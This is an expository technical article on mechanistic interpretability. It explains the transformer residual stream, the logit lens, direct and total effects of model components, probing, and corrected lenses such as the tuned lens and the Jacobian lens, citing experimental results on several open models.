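# Logit-Lens Readings of Intermediate Activations and the Ranking of Model Components

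## Transformers, the residual stream and the output matrix

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every word or word fragment in its input, and a stack of layers changes these vectors step by step. After the last layer, the model multiplies a vector by a fixed output matrix to get a score for each word that could come next. Researchers can also apply this matrix to vectors from earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, to get a rough view of which words the model scores highly part-way through its computation. They can also apply it to the vector produced by a single part of the network to see how much that part raises or lowers a given word's score, and they use these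 results to rank the parts by importance.

This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and examines whether such understanding makes AI systems safer. The readings and rankings depend on a few facts about the transformer, most of them simple algebra.

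### One position, from token to prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector, whose length, written $d$, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

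Northeastern's *Week 1*, a set of course notes for newcomers, uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a good model continues with "trumpet". The model can be drawn as one column per token, with the layers stacked from bottom to top. The prediction appears at the top of the last column, the one for "the". At the bottom of that column, the vector encodes little more than the word's identity, so any information about Miles Davis has to come from the other columns as the vector passes through the layers.

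The vector in one column, at whatever height, is the residual stream at that position. Each layer consists of several attention heads, which bring in information from other columns, and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on one column alone. Every head and every MLP layer computes a vector from the current residual stream and adds it to the stream. Let $x_0$ be the embedding, $a_{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. Then

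$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_h a_{\ell,h}, \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + m_\ell ,$$

where the MLP layer takes $x'_\ell$ as its input. (Some models feed the heads and the MLP layer from the same vector, which changes the values but not the additions.) After $L$ layers the final residual stream is a plain sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big).$$

Models that use position vectors or constant bias terms contribute a few more terms of the same sort.

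Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier layers wrote. Components add to the vector and never overwrite it, so a later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. They saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. A large term in the sum may therefore be mostly cancelled out in the total.

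They also point out that the individual coordinates of the stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix to match would give a model with identical behaviour, so it makes little sense to ask what the 300th number in the vector stands for. Interpreting the stream requires directions that the model connects to something outside the vector space, and the output matrix provides one such direction for each token in the vocabulary.

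### What a head reads and what it writes

An attention head does two separate jobs: it selects positions to take information from, and it transforms what it takes. For the selection, the head multiplies the residual stream at the current position $i$ by a query matrix to get a query vector $q_i$, and the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a key matrix to get a key vector $k_j$. The inner product of query and key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) gives a raw score for each position. A softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one:

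$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d_h})} .$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. For the transformation, a value matrix $W_V$ compresses the stream at each position to that width, the head averages the results using the attention weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ expands the average back to length $d$. The head output at position $i$ is

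$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The attention weights determine which positions a head reads from, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it writes. $W_V$ also selects which part of $x_j$ counts, but it always acts together with $W_O$, so the two behave as one matrix. Because the head's output passes through a vector of only $d_h$ numbers, each head can write only to a small subspace of the residual stream.

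Because where a head attends is computed separately from what it writes, a head can make systematic errors. In their one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The current word, "in" or "at", affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep". Given that attention, what the head writes depends only on "keep", so it has to promote "mind" and "bay" together. The same head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and the researchers often found errors of this type. The vector a head writes doesn't show why the head attended where it did, so explaining that requires examining the queries and keys separately.

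Treating heads one at a time involves no approximation. Standard code joins the results of all heads in a layer into one vector and multiplies it by one output matrix. The product equals the sum of each head's result times its own block of that matrix.

An MLP layer is simpler to write down and harder to interpret. It computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x'),$$

where $g$ is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out of $g$ are the neuron activations, and there are typically about four times as many of them as there are entries in the residual stream. The layer's output is then a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$, one column per neuron. As Barez and colleagues summarise the evidence, attention mostly moves and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often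 transform it and retrieve stored facts.

### From the final vector to probabilities

Before the output matrix comes a normalisation step, which keeps the vector at a standard scale. The version known as RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain, here collected in a diagonal matrix $G$:

$$\mathrm{norm}(x) = \frac{G\,x}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2}\; .$$

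GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and adds a learned constant at the end. Current models also normalise the input of every attention and MLP layer, but the equations above omit this step for readability.

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row has $d$ entries, as many as the residual stream. The row $u_v$ that belongs to token $v$ is its token direction. The token's logit, its raw score, is the inner product of that row with the normalised final stream:

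$$z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}\Big(x_0 + \sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big)\Big).$$

"Trumpet" gets a high logit when the normalised stream extends far along the direction for "trumpet". (Texts that write vectors as rows put the token directions in the columns of $W_U$. The arithmetic is the same.)

A token's direction in $W_U$ relates to producing that token next, rather than to having just received it as input. Elhage and colleagues therefore warn against taking the name "unembedding" to mean that $W_U$ undoes the embedding. In a model without any layers, the embedding goes straight to the unembedding, and the best such a model can do is predict which token usually follows the present one. The direct route from embedding to output still does some of this in full-sized models, where it tends to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

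A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the output, so a single logit has no meaning on its own. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Other researchers use the difference between the logits of two chosen tokens.

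### Linear and non-linear steps

The readings in later layers of this method all rely on linearity. If a step is linear, applying it to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and adding the results. The additions to the residual stream and the multiplications by $W_V$, $W_O$ and $W_U$ are linear. The nonlinear steps are the softmax over attention scores, the function $g$ in each MLP layer, the division by $\sigma$, and the softmax over logits.

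Not all of these nonlinearities are obstacles. Working with logits avoids the final softmax. For attention, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record all attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention heads, and leaving normalisation aside, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens. MLP layers cannot be made linear this way, because $g$ sits between their input and output. Their outputs are still terms in the final sum, however, which is enough to divide up a logit.

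The division by $\sigma$ is harder to handle because $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum. McGrath and colleagues fix $\sigma$ at its value from the actual run, which makes each logit linear in the component outputs. This decomposition is exact for a single run, and it doesn't change the order of the components at a position because they all share the same divisor. It is less informative about a run in which someone removes a component, since that would also change $\sigma$. The value of $\sigma$ also varies between inputs, so a contribution of a given raw size can count for more on one prompt than on another.

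Baroni (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every LayerNorm from each of the GPT-2 models with only a small increase in prediction loss. For GPT-2 XL, the largest, the loss on held-out text rose by 0.03. In these altered models, a component's contribution to a logit is its exact direct effect, because there is no normalisation divisor to hold fixed. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that, for a given input, a linear map reproduces the whole output of an unaltered model almost exactly. The map differs from input to input, so the model as a whole remains non-linear.

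Some recent models have dropped the plain sum. *GHC* (2026) describes residual connections as the backbone of modern language models, but lists two departures from uniform addition. Hyper-connections widen the residual stream into several parallel streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a version in which each layer mixes these streams using a matrix with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to one. Each component's output then passes through all later mixing matrices before it reaches the model's output. Attention Residuals instead let the model choose among representations from different depths, and Kimi (2026) built Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on them. Interpretability research on such designs has barely begun. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) released the first open-source model with DeepSeek's type of mixing to study what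 its streams do. The formulas here hold for the standard single stream.

### Direct and total effects

Researchers have to intervene on a component to test whether the model needs it, because a large term in the sum does not prove that it does. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zeros or with an average over other inputs and measure what changes. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another input, such as a prompt about a different musician. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) caution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that replacing outputs with zeros can push a model into states it never reaches on real text, which makes the result hard to trust.

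The total effect of such a change is the shift in the output when all later components change in response. The direct effect is the shift when every other component keeps its original value, so the change reaches the output only through the component's own term in the final sum. A component outside the last column has no direct effect on the prediction, because it can influence the last column only through an attention head.

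A component's direct effect on a logit can differ a good deal from its total effect, which is measured by ablating it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components then contribute 0.3 more. McGrath and colleagues measured both effects for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation might also disrupt later components. It was smaller for most layers and prompts, and the two measures agreed well only in the late layers. Early layers showed the opposite pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effects, which makes sense if their output is mainly used by later layers.

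### Two questions

Ferrando and colleagues divide interpretability methods into those that decode the information in a model's internal vectors and those that locate the parts responsible for a prediction. Decoding with the output matrix involves asking which tokens an intermediate vector favours and whether that reading reflects anything the model later uses. Locating methods look for the heads and MLP layers that matter for a given kind of output, such as the name of an instrument or the answer to a sum.

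Components can be ranked for a given kind of output over many inputs or on a single prompt. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers average a component's scores over many inputs when they want to account for a whole task, because this reduces the noise from single examples. Others trace one prompt at a time, because the computation can vary substantially between natural-language requests. A head that ranks high on average may contribute nothing on a particular prompt.

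## The logit lens: decoding the hidden state at each layer

The logit lens applies the model's last steps (normalisation, unembedding matrix and softmax) to the residual stream at an earlier layer. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at one position, the reading is

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_\ell)\big),$$

which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this shortcut omits. The model's real output depends on $x_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add to it:

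$$p_L = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(x_\ell + \textstyle\sum_{k>\ell}\Delta_k\big)\Big),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the combined output of the heads and the MLP layer in layer $k$. The lens sets every $\Delta_k$ to zero.

At the last layer, the logit lens skips no layers, so its reading must equal the model's output. This is a useful check on the code. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* and found that their last-layer readings matched the model's output token more than 99 per cent of the time. The normalisation affects the reading, though some texts leave it out of the formula. Dividing by $\sigma$ rescales all logits and so changes the probabilities, and the learned gain can also change the order of the tokens.

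### One reading, step by step

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people without a machine-learning background make these readings. In one example, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. The program runs the model once and stores the residual stream at every layer and position. The user then picks one stored vector, such as the one at the token "Tower" after layer 20. The program applies the model's final normalisation to the vector, multiplies the result by $W_U$, takes the softmax and sorts the tokens by probability. "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.

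Decoding every stored vector this way fills a table, here with one row per position and one column per layer. Each cell shows the top token, and the cell's colour usually represents a number such as that token's probability.

The word that follows "Tower" in the prompt is "is", so "France" makes little sense as a prediction of the next word. It looks more like a fact about the tower that later positions could retrieve through attention. A cell can therefore contain either a prediction of the next token or information for use at other positions, and the table doesn't show which. Each reading also covers only one token. Llama-3.1-70B splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so the lens can show at most a fragment of that word.

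### Reducing a cell to one number

Each cell summarises a distribution over 50,000 tokens or more. The top token is the easiest summary to read, but it leaves out the other tokens. The rank of a chosen token, usually the model's eventual answer, can show that answer rising from 5,000th place to third while the top token stays the same. But rank doesn't show how probable a token is, since one in second place might have a probability of 40 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

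Probability shows that difference, but it's a poor guide to tokens far from the top, whose probabilities are all near zero whether their logits are rising or falling. Entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, measures how spread out the distribution is. It doesn't depend on which tokens hold the probability, so a confident reading has low entropy whether it is right or wrong.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) use two measures in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. To find which components build up a preference for the right answer, they take its logit minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. Like a single logit, this difference can be divided among components. To measure how strongly the model prefers a wrong answer, they use the gap in probability between the token it outputs and the correct one, which is easier to interpret but can't be divided among components.

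The result also depends on which tokens are ranked. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked the open model Qwen3-8B to count animals in a passage. The correct digit was the top token in 0.0 per cent of prompts when ranked against all 152,000 tokens, and in 13.7 per cent when ranked only against the other digits from 1 to 9, where guessing would score 11 per cent.

### GPT-2 in 2020

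The method comes from the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), in which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist applied the output matrix to intermediate layers of the largest GPT-2 model. That model has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 entries. The test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

The guesses tended to improve with depth. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right type, and the layers after that gave better guesses, though some phases were sometimes missing. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the guess was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma and never settled on the correct "billion". The model's final top guess usually ranked high by the middle layers.

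GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a reading taken before the first layer returns the input token. Later readings almost never resembled that token. After a single layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input. nostalgebraist had expected the input to fade gradually, and speculated that the model immediately converts each token into a prediction, then refines it in the remaining layers.

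Part of this result came from the choice of measure. The comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another and changes when the two are swapped. Two commenters suggested measuring each layer against the input instead of the output, and doing so made the sudden jump much smaller. Input tokens also often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, far better than chance.

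One example suggests why a trace of the input might remain. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. At its first occurrence, the word was unusually well preserved through the network, perhaps so that later positions could copy it. The post warns that the activations probably contain other information that token scores cannot reveal, and this warning applies to all later uses of the method. A follow-up notebook from May 2021 applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, and needed a modified version for some of them.

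### Why intermediate vectors are readable

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the lens will work. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate the residual stream at every layer and still compute the same outputs, and the readings would then be meaningless.

Two features of ordinary training make this unlikely. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so directions keep their meaning unless training changes them. Training also usually includes weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, so a change spread over several layers incurs a smaller penalty than the same change made in one. As a rough illustration, a change of size 1 in one layer adds 1 to the penalty, while four changes of size ¼ add 4 × 1/16, or ¼.

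Belrose and colleagues tested step-by-step refinement on Pythia 6.9B, an open research model. If each layer improves the prediction a little, its output should point against the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the error grows fastest. In every layer, the cosine between the output and the gradient was negative at least 95 per cent of the time. The cosines were small, never exceeding 0.05 in size, but far larger than expected by chance in a space with over eight million dimensions (the streams of all positions taken together). For random vectors, 95 per cent of the cosines were above −0.0006. Deleting any single layer except the first hardly affected the model's predictions.

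The shared coordinates are only approximate. In Pythia 12B, the pattern of variances and correlations among the stream's entries is less similar between layers that are further apart. The last few layers therefore tend to give the best readings, although the final layer often changes the pattern sharply.

### Where readings fail

On GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. The 2021 notebook tried to repair this by running the stream through the model's last layer before decoding:

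$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(x_\ell + F_L(x_\ell)\big),$$

where $F_L$ stands for what the last layer adds. Belrose and colleagues found that this helped only partly.

GPT-Neo's token embeddings may contribute to this. According to a discussion under *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a post about the same family of models, the embeddings have an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector has a length of 11, so each embedding consists mostly of one constant vector. Unless later layers remove this constant, it pushes every reading towards the same tokens, whatever the input.

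The readings do show a systematic bias of this kind. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens distribution over many positions and compared it with the average of the model's own predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. The final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The sequence of readings therefore can't be taken as a belief that changes as evidence comes in, because its revisions are predictable in advance and a rational forecaster's should not be.

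They suggest two causes. Later layers may add updates whose average is not zero, and the lens discards these updates. A few entries of the residual stream also vary far more than the rest, and these entries differ from layer to layer. The next section covers learned corrections that target both problems.

The logit lens fails differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the top token is often the input token itself, the opposite of the GPT-2 result. Early layers give unreliable readings in most models. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early readings are mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent. This is probably because nearly all of the vocabulary is outside the top thousand, so an almost arbitrary choice would usually be one of those tokens.

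The logit lens still works poorly on some newer models. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models that process video, sound and text together, using multiple-choice questions about film clips. In several models the correct option had a high lens probability in the middle layers, but in three others its probability stayed near zero at every layer. One of these three, OmniVinci, correctly answered 75.4 per cent of ordinary questions about the picture, yet the correct option's lens probability peaked at 0.005.

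Drifting coordinates cannot fully explain such a low value, because the last-layer reading should equal the model's output. The value may be low because the model begins its reply with a token other than the bare option letter. Nguyen and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hidden states to detect questions with a false premise about the picture, and these were 83 to 99 per cent accurate across all three models. The lens was used to find an answer letter instead, so the two results are not directly comparable. The researchers base their conclusions on the classifiers.

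### Present, aligned, used

A reading of "Paris" at layer 20 might support any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the vector contains information about Paris, that this information lies along the output direction for "Paris", or that the model uses this information to produce its answer.

Researchers usually test whether stored vectors contain information about a property by training a probe, a simple and typically linear function, to predict that property from them. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, consider this a weak test, especially for easy tasks and long vectors, because a trained probe can find almost any usable pattern. They consider a correct lens reading more meaningful because the answer lies along a direction that the model itself later decodes.

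Information can be present without being aligned. Suppose a model stores a count $c$ by moving the stream a distance $c$ along some direction $w$ of length 1, so that $x = b + c\,w$. A probe that projects onto $w$ recovers $c$ exactly, up to a constant. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit of digit $k$ is

$$u_k \cdot x = u_k \cdot b + c\,(u_k \cdot w).$$

If $w$ is perpendicular to every digit's token direction $u_k$, the last term is zero. The digit logits are then the same for every count, so the lens can't be used to tell the counts apart.

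An answer that the logit lens decodes at an intermediate layer can also fail to reach the output. Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts containing wrongly labelled examples and found that intermediate readings were more accurate than the final output, so later layers were making the answers worse. They traced part of the drop in accuracy to a few attention heads that copy the false labels, and confirmed this by removing those heads.

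Only an intervention can test whether the model uses the information that the lens displays, which is why Barez and colleagues describe the lens as correlational. In the PatchLens example, the user copies the layer-20 vector at "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Because the user copies the whole vector, the test doesn't show whether the part that the lens displayed as "Paris" caused the change.

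Li and colleagues intervened on the output direction itself. With $\hat u$ as the answer's token direction scaled to length 1, they replaced the stream by

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(x\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u$$

and counted how often the model's answer switched between right and wrong. The results ranged from 0 per cent of cases to 55 per cent, depending on the model, task and layer. The 55 per cent comes from 20 problems. They also tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula removes the component, but at 10 it reverses it and makes it nine times as large. In one run at $\alpha = 10$ the text collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer word. The experiment shows that the direction can disrupt an answer, and only the runs at $\alpha = 1$ bear directly on whether the model needs it.

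### A count the lens cannot read

Garcia's study shows how far presence and alignment can diverge. Each of its 4,320 main prompts contains a passage and a question about it, such as how many cats it mentions. The true count is 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12, and the passages vary in length, spacing and the number of distracting animals. Most measurements are of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries.

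At each layer, Garcia averaged the residual stream over the positions where the passage mentions the animal and trained a linear probe to predict the count from that average. The best probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. With randomly shuffled counts, $R^2$ dropped to −0.04, so the probes were not just memorising. For counts from 1 to 9, a probe on the last token of the prompt gave the exact count 96 per cent of the time after rounding to a whole number.

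Garcia then applied the lens to the same averaged vectors for 500 prompts and took the highest-scoring number from 1 to 20 as the answer. Accuracy peaked at 23.4 per cent, at layer 21. Always guessing the same one of the six possible counts would score about 17 per cent.

The last position is a fairer test, because no single position in the model holds this average. There the lens reached 41.6 per cent accuracy at layer 26, close to the 38.6 per cent accuracy of the model's final output. The lens missed information that a probe could find, but it showed fairly well how much of that information would reach the output.

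To explain the gap, Garcia measured the cosine between the probes' weight vectors and the token directions of the numbers. Its average size was 0.016, and no layer exceeded 0.032. Random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space this large, gave 0.013, not a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.79$). By comparison, a probe for the token the model was about to predict had a cosine of 0.115. On multiple-choice questions, which the model answers well, the cosine with the directions for A, B, C and D was between 0.31 and 0.48.

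The result depends somewhat on how one defines the count direction. A probe's weights give the best direction for reading the count, which may differ from the direction in which the stream moves as the count grows. Garcia estimated the direction of movement from differences between average vectors in the last five layers and found a cosine of 0.038, about three times the random value. Garcia treats this as near chance too, but it suggests a weak alignment late in the network, which would fit the lens's partial success there.

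Garcia attributes the misalignment to training, which pulls each token direction towards the hidden states that usually precede that token. Digits mostly appear in dates, lists and similar contexts, and rarely as the result of counting. Further training of the nine digit directions supports this explanation. Training on arithmetic examples left the cosine near 0.01, while training on counting examples raised it from 0.007 to 0.028 and increased accuracy to 51.5 per cent.

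Other interventions show that the count is usable but doesn't reach the output:

| Change to Qwen3-8B | Correct among digits 1–9 | Correct in free generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrain only the nine digit directions | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Retrain small additions to the query and value matrices | 96.0% | 83.1% |

Retraining the digit directions helps only when the output is restricted to digits, because otherwise other tokens still score higher. Changing the attention matrices works much better, and it also raised the accuracy of last-layer lens readings from 9.3 to 71.8 per cent. The probe direction at layer 2 remained as far from the digit directions as before. The early encoding of the count therefore did not change, but the model became better at carrying it to the output.

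However, misalignment in the early layers cannot fully explain the failure. On more natural prompts, the same model counted correctly 88.7 per cent of the time, although the cosine was still only 0.015. Later layers can evidently translate the count when the prompt is familiar enough. This weakens Garcia's explanation of why models miscount, but it strengthens the case against relying on the lens alone, because the early layers can hold a count in a direction the lens cannot read, even when the model goes on to report that count correctly.

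Datta and colleagues found a similar gap when models counted letters in words. Probes recovered the count with over 80 per cent accuracy in most layers, while the models' answers were close to random guessing. Using lens readings, they argue that the last layers actively suppress the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention heads widened the wrong answer's probability lead by about 9 percentage points, and the final MLP layer widened it by about 8. But they computed these figures only on prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must finish ahead. Some late widening would appear even if the last layers only amplified an existing lead. Activation patching offers some independent support, since one head in the final layer consistently lowered the correct answer's score.

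### Checking the lens against Patchscopes

Li and colleagues used the lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. They checked these readings against Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model generate text describing the state's content. The comparison covered 8,864 reasoning steps from three models on seven sets of problems.

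| | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the lens finds the correct answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Only Patchscopes finds it | 24.4% | 23.8% |

If Patchscopes is right, the lens misses many answers that are present but almost never reports one that is absent. Li and colleagues therefore call it a conservative estimator. The evidence that it misses answers is stronger than the evidence that it rarely reports false ones. A detector that rarely fires will have few false alarms, so the 0.0 per cent means little unless the lens also found a good number of correct answers in the middle layers. The test also concerned only one answer chosen in advance, so it doesn't show that the top word in any given cell is trustworthy, and the readings from GPT-Neo and BLOOM suggest that it often isn't.

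Patchscopes can also err, because it runs the inserted state through further layers, which may compute an answer that the state did not yet contain. In the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction of the next token. In the middle of an argument, that token is usually another word of the argument, so a miss by the lens there need not be an error.

One of their examples shows the difference. Qwen2.5-14B was solving for the minimum of an expression and wrote an inequality showing that the expression is at least 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum is 16. The lens detected that the model was about to state the answer, one step after the written reasoning had produced it.

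## Corrected lenses: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it already had the form that the output matrix expects. Two corrected lenses first pass the vector through a map that researchers fit once per layer, over many inputs, and then apply to any prompt. A reading at layer $\ell$ becomes

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)\big),$$

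where $A_\ell$ is a $d \times d$ matrix and $b_\ell$ a constant vector. With $A_\ell$ equal to the identity and $b_\ell$ equal to zero, this is the logit lens. The tuned lens, from 2023, trains both so that the reading matches the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from July 2026, leaves out $b_\ell$ and uses for $A_\ell$ the average effect that a small change in $x_\ell$ has on the final residual stream. The two lenses often show different words for the same vector, because they are fitted to different targets.

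### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens in two steps, one for each cause they suspected behind the logit lens's biased readings. The learned constant $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of what the later layers add, and the learned matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for the drift in coordinates between layers. Training then minimises the KL divergence between the model's output $p_L$ and the reading:

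$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell)\big].$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the word that actually came next in the text, so it gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model has not learned. The unembedding matrix stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues also tried training a new one for each layer, but this took longer and often gave worse predictions. With 1,600 entries in the stream and 50,000 tokens, each new unembedding also has 80 million parameters, compared with 2.6 million for $A_\ell$.

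Every map starts at the identity, so training starts from the logit lens and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps takes under an hour on eight GPUs.

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had less of the bias described above than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity on every model they tested, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts the text, so a perplexity of 20 means the prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. The tuned lens gave plausible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B well before layer 21, where the logit lens starts to work, and it also worked on BLOOM. This let the researchers use BLOOM and GPT-Neo to repeat Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's experiments with falsely labelled examples. Accuracy again peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last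 one.

The drift is also gradual, since a map trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. That loss grows as the layers' covariances become less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78). Maps also keep working after the model is trained further. When Belrose and colleagues applied maps trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, the maps did as well on chat text as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

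A lens could predict the output well using features that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. In the first, they searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They removed each direction by setting the stream's component along it to that component's average value. They then removed the same directions from the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that mattered to the lens but not to the model.

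In the second test, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the stream's content along them with content from another input. They then compared the resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output. These changes were more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These tests show that the tuned lens relies on features the model uses to reach its answer. They don't establish whether the displayed word is present at that layer. A lens trained to predict the output might use features indicating that a question asks for a colour to display the most likely colour, long before the model has computed which colour is right. The model would still use those features to reach its answer.

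### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, raised this objection to the tuned lens and proposed the J-lens, which measures what a vector tends to make the model output, now or later in the text. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on their work, illustrates the kind of reading they wanted with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", given to the 34-layer open model Gemma-3-4B. To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal, which the prompt never names. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24.

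The lens takes its name from the Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final stream per unit of change in the $j$-th number of $x_\ell$. For a small change $\delta$ at position $t$, the final stream at position $t'$ moves by approximately

$$\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

The later layers are non-linear, so this table differs from prompt to prompt. On a single prompt, it also mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the way the word is used in that prompt, and Gurnee and colleagues want to separate the two. In the prompt about webs, strengthening "spider" raises the score of "eight" because the sentence leads up to a number of legs. In a story set in a cellar, the same change might raise "crawled". An effect on "spider" itself should appear in many contexts. Suppose the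 change raises "eight" by 3 in only one of a hundred prompts, and raises "spider" by 1 in all of them. The average effect is then 0.03 on "eight" and 1 on "spider".

The J-lens therefore uses the average over prompts, over positions $t$, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell x_\ell)\big).$$

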